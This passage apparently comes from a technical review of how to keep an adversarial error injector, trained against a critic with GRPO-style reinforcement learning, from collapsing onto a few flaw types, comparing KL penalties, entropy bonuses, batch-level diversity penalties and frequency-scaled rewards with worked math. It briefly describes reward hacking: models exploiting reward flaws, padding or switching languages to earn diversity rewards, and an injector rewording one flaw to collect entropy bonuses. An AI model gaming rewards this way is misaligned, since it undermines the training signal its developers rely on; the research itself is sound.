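Instability also remains a problem. Damani and colleagues say that engineering effort reduced it but did not eliminate it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a discriminator to reward a model's reasoning, lists mode collapse under dense rewards as a problem for future work. It suggests adopting the Wasserstein objective, an alternative from GAN research.

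## Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

None of the rewards described so far depends on how varied an injector's errors are. The usual remedies are a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, both of which APRM adds to its objective.

### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose the starting model picks family *i* with probability $p_i^{\text{ref}}$, and edits from that family earn an average reward of $r_i$ from a fixed critic. With a KL penalty of weight *β*, the injector maximizes

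$$J = \sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one family to another can't change *J*. This means that $r_i - \beta \ln(p_i/p_i^{\text{ref}})$ must have the same value for every family, and solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i^* = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_i^{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. Each family's starting share is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large *β* keeps the injector near its starting mix, and a small one lets the reward decide.

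An entropy bonus of weight *c* adds *cH* to the objective, and the optimum becomes

$$p_i^* \propto \left(p_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+c)} e^{r_i/(\beta+c)}$$

The bonus flattens the starting mix. If *c* equals *β*, the exponent is 1/2, so two families that began at 4 to 1 count as 2 to 1. The bonus also weakens the effect of the reward, because *β* + *c* replaces *β*. With no KL penalty, the starting mix has no effect and only the rewards matter.

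In the earlier example with APRM's reward values, off-by-one edits earned 0.435 more reward on average than unjustified assumptions. If both families start equally common, a KL penalty with a weight of 1 leaves off-by-one edits with 61% of the total, and a weight of 0.1 leaves them with 99%.

### Nonzero probability and variety

Juneja and colleagues use the formula to argue that APRM's injector cannot collapse. The exponential is always positive, so if the starting model gives every possible edit some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the injector can't end up with a deterministic distribution or a "low-support" one, which rules out most edits.

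The proof assumes a finite set of possible edits, a fixed expected reward for each edit, and an injector that reaches the exact optimum. The first assumption is harmless, since APRM limits the length of an edit. The second fails while the critic is learning. The third may not hold either, since gradient training may not find the game's equilibrium, according to a footnote in the paper.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion does not show that the injector's edits will be varied. A language model computes its word probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so an injector trained without any penalty also gives every edit some probability. Variety depends on how large those probabilities are. Juneja and colleagues set both weights to 0.01, and with a gap of 0.435, off-by-one edits are then about 2.8 billion times as common as unjustified assumptions under the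 formula. Their run lasted 5,000 steps with a batch size of 4, so an injector at that optimum would almost certainly never have produced an unjustified assumption.

The KL penalty has so little effect because abandoning a family adds very little to it. If an injector drops a family that started with a 10% share and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats. At a weight of 0.01, that lowers the objective by 0.001. Collapsing completely onto a family that started at 40% lowers it by 0.009. Either change still improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than its penalty.

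The family averages make collapse look more certain than it is. The formula also applies to individual edits, and in the example 28.5% of off-by-one edits and 30% of unjustified assumptions earn the full reward of 1. If the critic always gives the same edit the same verdict, and the injector can learn which edits succeed, the optimum for a small weight keeps the successful edits from both families, and 49% of them are off-by-one edits. A real injector probably falls between collapse and this near-even mix, since it can learn that off-by-one edits work well in general long before it learns which unjustified assumptions will pass.

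Juneja and colleagues tested the entropy bonus by removing it. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 86.4% on MATH, from 73.0% to 69.4% on JEEBench and from 90.0% to 85.5% on OlympiadBench. The bonus helped, but solver accuracy doesn't measure how varied the injected errors were. The injector and the critic both had the bonus, so the gain may have come from its effect on the critic. The ablation has no run that removes only the KL penalty.

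The bonus may also have helped by damping rotation. In the two-family game from the comparison with GANs, the injector and the critic circle around an even split. Near that split, the entropy of the injector's mix is approximately ln 2 − 2*x*², where *x* is the distance from it. If both players receive a bonus of weight *c*, the equations become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2y - 4cx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2x - 4cy$$

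An entropy bonus turns the circle into an inward spiral. A KL penalty toward an even mix has the same effect, so APRM's weights on the two terms can be added, giving 0.02. With that total, each turn of the spiral would be about 22% smaller than the last.

This damping doesn't extend to every game. Juneja and colleagues prove convergence to a unique equilibrium by arguing that the penalties make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, and the game therefore strongly monotone. The second step needs a further condition. Suppose one player controls *x* and the other *y*, and each earns *kxy* minus *τ*/2 times the square of its own variable. Both objectives are strongly concave, but if *k* is larger than *τ*, the players push each other away from the equilibrium at zero. The guarantee holds only if the penalties are strong enough relative to how strongly the players' rewards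 interact.

### Equal rewards keep the starting imbalance

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the optimum itself is often narrow, so a policy that collapses may simply have solved the problem it was given. Their main tool is the ratio between two outputs, in which *Z* cancels:

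$$\ln \frac{p_1^*}{p_2^*} = \ln \frac{p_1^{\text{ref}}}{p_2^{\text{ref}}} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

When two outputs start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.001, which they describe as common, make the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the weight.

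The earlier example, in which off-by-one edits and flipped signs earn equal rewards, illustrates the second case. With a small KL penalty, the failing edits vanish from the optimum, and off-by-one edits remain twice as common as flipped signs. The penalty keeps this imbalance from growing but doesn't reduce it. Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight would lower the ratio to 1.4 to 1.

If both the rewards and the starting shares differ, the weight *β* determines which family is more common. Suppose off-by-one edits start at 60% and earn a reward of 0.3, while missing preconditions start at 5% and earn 0.5. At the optimum, the two are equally common when *β* is 0.2/ln 12, or about 0.08. Off-by-one edits are more common above that value and less common below it. Neither family is more than three times as common as the other only when *β* is between about 0.056 and 0.14, and that range moves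 as the critic learns and the rewards change.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred.

The optimum can't fully explain this result. It keeps the starting ratio between the two answers, so a preference for 1 should not become a complete absence of 2 unless the preference was extreme to begin with. It also doesn't explain why a run would settle on 2. Random sampling probably contributed. At a weight of 0.01, a family that has doubled its odds relative to the starting model loses only 0.007 in reward, which is tiny compared with the random variation in a small group of samples.

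Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum is even. It picks out the outputs in a batch whose reward exceeds a threshold and takes the one that the starting model considers most likely as an anchor, *z*. Every other output *y* above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{p^{\text{ref}}(z)}{p^{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the starting model's preference for the anchor, so all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. Outputs below the threshold keep their original reward. In many MARA runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the format.

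The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. For creative questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the increase to 4.62 suggests a real improvement. A measure based on the meaning of the answers fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 with GRPO and between 0.186 and 0.193 with MARA. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but these molecules did not cover a clearly wider range of chemical structures.

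MARA would need to be adapted for an injector. It makes individual texts equally likely, so a family with 900 successful edits would still be nine times as common as one with 100. It also gives a higher reward to text that is improbable under the starting model, which could encourage odd phrasing. Researchers could instead use the starting probability of the whole family, estimated by labeling a sample of the starting model's edits. If 40% of those edits are off-by-one errors and 2% are missing preconditions, and both kinds succeed equally often, missing preconditions would need an extra reward of 0.01 × ln 20, or about 0.03, to become as common as off-by-one errors at the optimum with a KL penalty weight of 0.01.

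### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues state that maximizing expected return leads to collapse regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties. Their proof covers only the objective without either term. A KL penalty in effect replaces each family's reward with

$$r_i - \beta \ln \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

and the gradient flow then uses this adjusted reward. A family that has outgrown its starting share is worth less, and one that has shrunk is worth more. With off-by-one edits and flipped signs, the flow then ends at the starting ratio of 2 to 1 instead of moving all edits to off-by-one bounds.

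Juneja and colleagues prove that the optimum with a penalty keeps every family, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that it may keep some at a vanishingly small share. The results are therefore compatible, although some of the claims based on them are too strong. Whether an injector stays varied depends on the size of the penalty relative to the differences in reward, and on how much variety it loses by chance during training.

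Another cause of collapse is the model's limited flexibility. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones. The ideal policy would keep the starting model's distribution over valid outputs and remove everything else, but a neural network may be unable to represent that policy exactly. Only imperfect policies are then available, and if the KL weight is small enough, any advantage in validity outweighs closeness to the starting model.

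Suppose one achievable injector is varied, succeeds 95% of the time and diverges from the starting model by 1 nat. Another has collapsed onto easy edits, succeeds 99% of the time and diverges by 3.5 nats. The collapsed injector gets 0.04 more reward but is penalized for 2.5 more nats, so it has the higher objective whenever *β* is below 0.016. The paper predicts the general effect qualitatively.

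Training can also go wrong when the reference model is narrow. *SAGE* reports that a KL penalty can concentrate learning on approaches that already dominate, while removing the penalty can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward. It keeps the penalty but adjusts the reference model, using signals such as the model's uncertainty as it reasons.

### The direction of the penalty

The KL divergence isn't symmetric. The penalty in the formulas above is the reverse KL, which averages $\ln(p/p^{\text{ref}})$ over outputs of the model in training. The forward KL averages $\ln(p^{\text{ref}}/p)$ over outputs of the starting model, so it becomes infinite if the injector drops a family completely. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty as well:

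$$p_i^* = \frac{\beta\, p_i^{\text{ref}}}{\Lambda - r_i}$$

Here Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the shares add up to 1. The weaker family now shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight instead of exponentially. The table gives the optimal share of unjustified assumptions in the example with a reward gap of 0.435 and equal starting shares.

| Penalty weight | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
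|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1% |

GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward penalty does not ensure variety, and they attribute coverage mainly to the penalty's weight, the rewards and the starting probabilities. They are right when rewards are equal, because both penalties then preserve the starting ratio. But when rewards are unequal and the weight is small, their formula gives the forward penalty a very large advantage. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers have neglected the choice of divergence as a way to keep reasoning models from losing variety.

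Forward KL can hurt a model that needs only one right answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. An injector might benefit from the extra entropy, since it is meant to supply varied errors.

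The usual GRPO penalty, nominally a reverse KL, may already act more like a forward KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common ways of estimating the reverse KL from samples. For each token, with ratio $\rho = p^{\text{ref}}/p$, K1 is $-\ln \rho$ and K3 is $\rho - 1 - \ln \rho$. Both are correct on average. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and the gradient it gets depends on both the choice of estimate and whether that estimate goes into the reward or directly into the loss.

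| Estimate and placement | Effect on the gradient | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average, so no penalty, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Follows the forward KL of each token | Stable |

In the table, "collapse" means a loss of accuracy, not of variety. K1 in the reward gave the most accurate models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a weight of 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. That ranking may not hold if the aim is a varied injector, because K3 in the loss gives some of the protection of a forward KL.

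The protection would be most direct for an injector that names an error type before it writes the edit, as SPC's does, because the penalty then acts on the choice of type. But a type that has stopped appearing gets no correction until the injector happens to sample it again, and the correction is then very large because it scales with *ρ*.

### Rewording the same flaw

An entropy bonus for a language model normally applies to its choice of words. If each edit belongs to one family, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

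$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{family}) + \sum_i p_i\, H(\text{text} \mid \text{family } i)$$

The second part measures how varied the injector's wording is within an error family. An injector that uses one family with 100 equally likely wordings has a text entropy of 4.6 nats, while one that uses ten equally common families with a single wording each has 2.3 nats. The bonus is therefore twice as large for the collapsed injector.

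Longer outputs make the imbalance worse. Suppose an injector writes 100 tokens per edit with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, or 50 nats in total. If it chooses evenly among five families, that choice accounts for 1.6 of those nats. The injector could collapse onto one family and recover the full bonus by raising its average entropy per token from 0.5 to 0.516 nats. Slightly more variation in variable names, comments or word order would be enough.

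With an entropy bonus alone and equal rewards, the optimal policy makes every successful text equally likely, so a family's share is proportional to the number of ways to write it. In the grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a policy that used all 42 paths equally often would reach the endpoint with 35 paths 83% of the time. Their GRPO policy reached it almost every time, so the bonus was also too weak to keep path use even.

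They then kept the bonus but also scaled each reward according to how often its endpoint appeared. Both endpoints stayed common throughout training, even though the policy used only a few of the paths to each. Scaling by endpoint preserved the variety that the bonus for varied actions had failed to preserve. This experiment is the closest available analogue to comparing a bonus for varied wording with one for varied flaw families, but the grid has two known endpoints, and an injector would need a taxonomy or a measure of similarity to distinguish flaw families.

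Hu, Wang and colleagues make the same diagnosis for language models in *Rewarding the Rare*. They argue that reasoning models lose variety in their solutions because training regularizes individual tokens instead of the diversity of whole sets of solutions. Their method assigns rewards to complete solutions.

KL divergence splits into a family part and a wording part, as entropy does. However, an injector cannot satisfy a KL penalty by rewording its errors, because any departure from the starting model's wording increases the penalty. The penalty also does not reward new families of errors.

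### Choosing and monitoring the weight

The ratio formula gives a starting point for the weight. If two families start out equally common and their average rewards differ by Δ, keeping their ratio below *R* in the optimum requires

$$\beta + c \geq \frac{\Delta}{\ln R}$$

The weights must total at least 0.19, nearly ten times APRM's total, to keep the ratio at or below 10 to 1 when the gap is 0.435. With SPC's reward values, the gap between the same two families is only 0.03, and a total of 0.013 is enough. Changing the reward can therefore increase variety more than raising the bonus. These figures use family averages, which overstate the problem if the injector can tell good edits from bad ones within a family. Varied wording can also raise text entropy without making the mix of families more varied, so the formula is most reliable for a KL penalty or a bonus calculated from family labels.

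GRPO complicates the calculation because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In an even mix of the two families under APRM's values, the standard deviation is about 0.75, so the required total rises from 0.19 to 0.25. It can rise much further as the critic improves. If only 5% of edits earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.22 and GRPO magnifies every difference in reward by a factor of more than four, so a penalty that was strong enough early in training may become too weak.

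The optimum also poorly predicts where a short run ends. With SPC's weight of 0.1 and its starting success rate of about 4%, the formula predicts that nearly every edit will eventually be valid and fool a fixed critic. After two rounds, the actual rate was about 10%. SPC's balanced batches and imitation term make the comparison rough, but its injector clearly stopped far from the optimum. For runs like this, the starting mix and the length of training probably affect variety more than the exact weight does.

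Researchers therefore need to track both family entropy and text entropy during training. The average of −ln *p* over a sample of valid edits estimates the text entropy, and subtracting the family entropy leaves the part that comes from wording. If text entropy holds steady while family entropy falls, the injector is getting its bonus by varying its wording, and a larger bonus is unlikely to help. If both fall, a larger bonus or stopping earlier may help.

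If the KL weight is too large, the injector stays close to its starting model and keeps that model's failures. In SPC, a penalty strong enough to prevent the injector from changing at all would leave nearly four in five edits invalid. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics, where accuracy fell as the weight increased in both stable set-ups.

Too large an entropy bonus does more damage, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than a valid error. Suppose invalid edits outnumber valid ones by a million to one, and valid edits earn a reward of 0 while invalid ones earn −1. With an entropy bonus alone, 99.8% of edits are valid at the optimum if the bonus has a weight of 0.05, but only about 2% are if the weight is 0.1. A KL penalty discourages nonsense, but the entropy bonus weakens this protection. If the two have equal weights, a text that is a million times less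 likely than another under the starting model is treated as only a thousand times less likely.

One way to limit the damage is to reward diversity only when the output is good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* does this with a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt using a frozen reference model. The threshold is meant to stop models from earning the diversity reward by switching languages, padding their answers or giving irrelevant ones. For an injector, the validity check could serve as the threshold.

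Even then, variety lowers the validity rate, because some families are harder to inject. In the running example, an injector that collapses onto off-by-one edits has a validity rate of 95%, while an even mix of those and unjustified assumptions has 72.5%. But the share of edits that are both valid and missed by the critic is about 29% in both cases, so the even mix wastes more attempts but supplies about as many errors that the critic still needs to learn.

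## Rewards that compare flaws within a batch

An entropy bonus rewards a new wording of an old flaw as readily as a new kind of flaw. A more direct remedy is to compare the edits in a batch and give less reward to those that repeat others. The idea comes from GAN research, where the discriminator made the comparison.

### Discriminators that compare samples

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) point out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that an ordinary discriminator processes each sample separately. When a generator is about to collapse, the discriminator's gradient points in roughly the same direction for many similar samples, and nothing pushes them apart. Once the samples are identical, training can move them around together but can't separate them.

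Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, adds a layer that compares samples. An earlier layer of the discriminator turns each sample $x_i$ into a list of *A* features, $\mathbf{f}(x_i)$. The new layer multiplies this list by a learned *A* × *B* × *C* array of numbers, which gives a matrix $M_i$ with *B* rows and *C* columns. It then compares each row with the same row for every other sample and converts the distance into a closeness score:

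$$c_b(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_{1}\right)$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows, so the score is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for very different ones. Finally, the layer adds up the scores for each row:

$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_b(x_i, x_j)$$

The next layer receives these *B* sums along with the original features. In a batch of 64 identical images, every sum is 64. If each image is at a distance of 5 from all the others, every sum is about 1.4. The discriminator computes the sums for real and generated images in separate batches, so it can learn which sums are normal for real data and treat higher ones as a sign of a generated image. It still classifies each image separately. Because the closeness scores are differentiable, the gradient also indicates how to change each generated image to make it less like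 the others in its batch.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives *m* samples at once, either all real or all generated, and classifies the whole set as real or generated. Only the discriminator's input layer needs to be larger.

Packing makes missing modes easier to detect. Suppose the real data contain ten equally common kinds of image. One generator drops two kinds and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, but five kinds each make up 14% of its output and the other five each make up 6%. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible discriminator of single images is right 60% of the time against either generator. If it judges pairs, it is right 68% of the time against the generator that dropped two kinds, but only 62% against the other.

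Lin and colleagues tested packing on the images of three handwritten digits that Metz and colleagues had also used. A standard GAN covered an average of 79 of the 1,000 digit combinations, while packing two images covered all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Minibatch discrimination covered only about 25. In a separate test with much smaller networks, however, it covered 264 combinations and the standard GAN covered 79. Its failure on the larger networks therefore probably came from unstable training. Lin and colleagues suggest that its discriminator had too many parameters, 48 million compared with 4.3 million in the packed version.

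### Moving the comparison into the reward

To discourage repetition, a program compares the edits in a batch and lowers each edit's reward according to how much it repeats the others. Packing several edits into the critic's input would not have this effect, because a critic, unlike a discriminator, has no target distribution to compare the set with. The comparison has to be part of the injector's reward because the gradient can't pass through sampled words.

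The comparison can cover one GRPO group (several edits of the same function) or a whole training batch, with edits of many functions. A batch gives more reliable counts, but a penalty based on them has no effect within a group whose edits all belong to one family. For example, if off-by-one edits are too common in the batch and all eight edits of one function are off-by-one edits, each loses the same amount of reward, and GRPO removes that difference when it subtracts the group's average.

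Researchers also have to choose how to measure similarity. Word overlap takes the least compute, but it can mislead for small edits. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` and changing `j < m` to `j <= m` are both off-by-one errors, yet the new lines share only the comparison sign. The first new line overlaps more with `i > n`, a different kind of error that reverses the comparison.

Embeddings can capture similar meanings in different words but may fail to reflect small logical differences. In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 403 pairs of solutions in which a model had reached different answers to the same competition problem. They embedded the full solutions and found a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 76.4% of the pairs. Embedding only the changed step might work better.

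A third option is to use a classifier to assign each edit to a flaw family. This measures what matters most for training the critic, and the labels are easy to count, but someone has to define the families first and the classifier has to be accurate.

### R-Zero's penalty for common questions

The best-documented penalty on word overlap was used to train question proposers, not error injectors. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started a proposer and a solver from the same base model and trained them on mathematics without outside problems. The solver answers each question ten times, and the proposer's reward is highest when five of those answers match the most common one.

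The penalty uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. R-Zero defines the distance between two questions as 1 − BLEU and groups questions into clusters, merging clusters while their average distance is below 0.5. Each question loses the share of the batch that its cluster occupies:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

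Here $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one, |*C*| is the size of the cluster and *B* is the size of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question in a cluster of 64 loses 0.5, while a question alone in its cluster loses less than 0.01.

Without the penalty, the solver's average score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 28.7 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that varied questions matter, but they don't report how varied the questions were in either run. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later system for training a proposer and a solver, uses the penalty unchanged, as its appendix describes.

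Later measurements show that the penalty did not keep the questions varied. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell over the rounds of training while repetition rose. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to sort samples of 200 R-Zero training questions by mathematical task. The five largest types made up 17% of the sample in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

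R-Zero's clustering split the largest question type in the fifth round into 22 clusters. If a type makes up 30% of a batch and forms one cluster, each question loses 0.30 in reward. If it splits evenly into 22 clusters, each question loses only about 0.014, although the solver still trains on the same task.

Li and colleagues replaced the clusters with direct comparisons in their own system, R-Quest. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with *K* others drawn at random from the batch and judges whether they set the same kind of task. A single match reduces the question's reward to zero. If a share *p* of the other questions would match, the chance of passing is about

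$$(1-p)^K$$

With *K* = 8, a question passes 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, and 6% of the time if its type makes up 30%. A batch of 128 then takes 1,024 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 8,128.

In R-Quest's fifth round, the five largest types made up 24% of the questions. R-Quest also trains the solver to reject invalid questions, so the new comparisons may explain only part of the difference from R-Zero. The solver gained little from the variety itself. When Li and colleagues removed the comparisons but kept the validity training, the best average score on mathematics fell only from 51.6 to 51.0. Doubling *K* to 16 made the questions more varied but the solver worse. Li and colleagues suggest that such a strict check also rejects harder versions of familiar tasks. An injector could have the same problem, since a critic may need to see subtle off-by-one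 errors after it has learned to catch obvious ones.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose as a remedy for collapse, divides each reward by how often the outcome appears in its group. With GRPO they call it IPS-GRPO:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{\max(\hat p, \epsilon)}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the outcome's share of the group, and *ε* is a lower limit that prevents extreme rewards. The division cancels the factor in the policy gradient that lets a common outcome grow faster than a rare one with the same advantage. For an injector, the outcome would be the flaw family.

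Suppose an injector writes eight edits of one function, and all eight are valid errors that the critic misses. Six are off-by-one edits, one flips a sign and one leaves out a case. Every edit earns a reward of 1, so plain GRPO learns nothing from the group. Scaling changes this:

| Flaw family | Edits | Share of the group | Scaled reward per edit | Advantage per edit before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
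| Off-by-one | 6 | 75% | 1.33 | −1.67 |
| Sign flip | 1 | 12.5% | 8 | +5 |
| Missing case | 1 | 12.5% | 8 | +5 |

The scaled rewards of each family add up to 8, however many edits it has. The average reward is 3 because there are three families, so a family with *n* edits has a total advantage of 8 − 3*n*. This is negative for any family with more than a third of the group's edits, so off-by-one edits become less likely even though every one of them fooled the critic.

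Sinha and colleagues prove that, with exact frequencies and a fixed critic, each outcome's share becomes proportional to its reward. In the earlier example, 30% of unjustified assumptions and 28.5% of off-by-one edits were valid and missed by the critic. If only those edits earn reward, the plain objective is highest when every edit is an unjustified assumption. With scaling, unjustified assumptions settle at 51% of edits and off-by-one edits at 49%.

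This result depends on how the program counts frequencies. If it counts each family's share of successful edits instead of its share of all edits, every family that succeeds at all ends up with an equal share in the same idealized model. Counting all edits concentrates practice on what the critic still misses, but a family that the critic always catches disappears, and the critic may then lose the ability to catch it.

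Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, the benchmark on which plain GRPO had covered only a small part of the valid answers.

| HypoSpace task | Valid answers covered by GRPO | Valid answers covered by IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Variety is easier to score in these tasks than in injected errors. Each task has a finite list of valid answers, and a program can check exactly whether two answers are the same. Injected errors would have to be sorted by a classifier, whose mistakes would distort the frequencies.

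The method also helped in drug design, where the rewards varied by degree. Limited to 10,000 reward calculations, it found 1,580 distinct molecules above a high reward threshold, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418. On a harder version that restricted the chemical reactions, with half as many calculations and a lower threshold, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. But these tests didn't include plain GRPO, so some of the gain could come from replacing REINVENT's training algorithm.

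Hu and colleagues use frequency differently. GRPO first normalizes the rewards, and their method then multiplies each advantage by

$$w = \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where *f* is the number of solutions in the group that use the same strategy and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. In the group of eight successful edits, all normalized advantages are zero, so the weights have nothing to multiply. IPS-GRPO scales the rewards before normalization and does get a signal from this group.

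Both methods reduce the advantage of common families in mixed groups. In the earlier group of four successful off-by-one edits, two successful sign flips and two failures, plain GRPO gave off-by-one edits a total advantage of 2.3 and sign flips 1.15. With *α* = 1, Hu and colleagues' weights give each family a total of 0.58, so both grow without changing their ratio. IPS-GRPO gives off-by-one edits zero advantage and sign flips a positive one, which reduces the imbalance.

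### Negative rewards and small groups

Scaling fails with negative rewards. Suppose the critic catches all eight edits in the example, and each earns −1, as in SPC. The scaled rewards are −1.33 for each off-by-one edit and −8 for each of the other two. The advantages are then +1.67 for each off-by-one edit and −5 for each of the others, so the update makes off-by-one edits, already the dominant family, even more common.

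The proof by Sinha and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires that rewards never be negative. With APRM's values, the average reward was +0.235 for off-by-one edits and −0.20 for unjustified assumptions. Shares proportional to those rewards would be 671% and −571%, which is impossible.

One solution is to add 1 to each of APRM's rewards, so that an invalid edit earns 0, a caught error 1 and a missed error 2. The two families then settle at 61% and 39%. In plain GRPO, adding a constant changes nothing, because the group average rises by the same amount. With scaling, a larger constant makes the final mix more even, but one that is too large also rewards invalid edits.

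Small groups cause a different problem, because they give poor estimates of rare families' frequencies. In a group of eight, any family that appears has a share of at least 12.5%. When a family with a true share of 1% appears, its reward is usually multiplied by 8 instead of 100, and a family that never appears gets no boost.

Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and the lower limit *ε* in the causal inference task. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO covered 17.6% of the valid answers, barely more than the 16.0% reported for plain GRPO. With groups of eight, coverage was 27.5% when *ε* was 0.01 or 0.1 and 42.0% when it was 0.2. The two smaller values of *ε* give the same result because any outcome that appears in a group of eight has a share of at least 0.125.

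Larger groups did not consistently do better. Groups of 32 covered 26% to 35%, depending on the limit, and groups of 64 covered 37% to 42%. The 43.9% in the main results came from groups of 16 with a limit of 0.2 and was the highest of the 15 combinations. An injector would probably need its own search for good settings.

GRPO's normalization adds another source of noise. Suppose a group has two families and all eight edits succeed. With a split of 7 to 1, normalization reduces the rarer family's total advantage from 6 to 2.6. With a split of 5 to 3, it raises that total from 2 to 3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the correction stronger for the nearly balanced group than for the lopsided one, even though the smaller imbalance may be due to chance. Subtracting the average without dividing, as SPC does, avoids this.

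### Spreading penalties over wrong answers

Liu and colleagues studied how to preserve variety among errors that a model should eventually stop making. They trained solvers, not injectors. To see which problems a solver improves on, they first sampled 32 answers per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. The model improved on about 80% of the problems in the quarter with the most varied wrong answers, and less often on problems where it kept giving the same wrong answer.

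Their method, Error Diversity Advantage Shaping (EDAS), adjusts the advantages of wrong answers after the normal calculation. In mathematics, two wrong solutions belong to the same class if their final answers are equal. In programming, the class is the type of failure, such as a syntax error or a wrong output. If $p_k$ is the share of a solution's class among the $N_w$ wrong solutions in the group and *H* is the entropy of those shares, the adjustment is

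$$\Delta = \alpha S\, \frac{-\ln p_k - H}{\ln N_w}$$

Here *S* is the average size of the wrong solutions' advantages, and *α* is 0.4. Common errors get a larger penalty and rare ones a smaller one, and the adjustments add up to zero. If all the wrong solutions are the same, each gets an extra penalty of 0.2*S* instead. A final cap limits each adjustment to half of the original advantage, so a wrong solution always keeps some penalty.

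Suppose a group contains four correct solutions and six wrong ones. Five of the wrong solutions give the same answer, and the sixth gives a different one. GRPO gives every wrong solution an advantage of −0.82. EDAS changes this to −0.87 for the five common errors and −0.57 for the rare one.

Liu and colleagues mainly combined EDAS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that draws new samples when the solutions in a group are all correct or all wrong.

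| Model and tasks | Average with DAPO | Average with DAPO and EDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 47.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 51.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 54.2 | 55.6 |

The wrong answers also stayed more varied. With EDAS, an average of 144 groups per training step contained at least two different wrong answers, compared with 90 without it. The increase can't be explained by more wrong answers, since the model trained with EDAS was right more often. Liu and colleagues note that ten solutions per problem may be too few to estimate the entropy well when many kinds of error are possible.

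The aim is different for an injector, because its successful errors are the ones that need to be varied. EDAS could still complement inverse probability scaling by handling the negative rewards that scaling gets wrong. When an injector fails with both common and rare kinds of edit, EDAS would penalize the rare ones less, giving the injector more chances to try them. Scaling could then apply only to edits that fool the critic.

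### How an injector can game each measure

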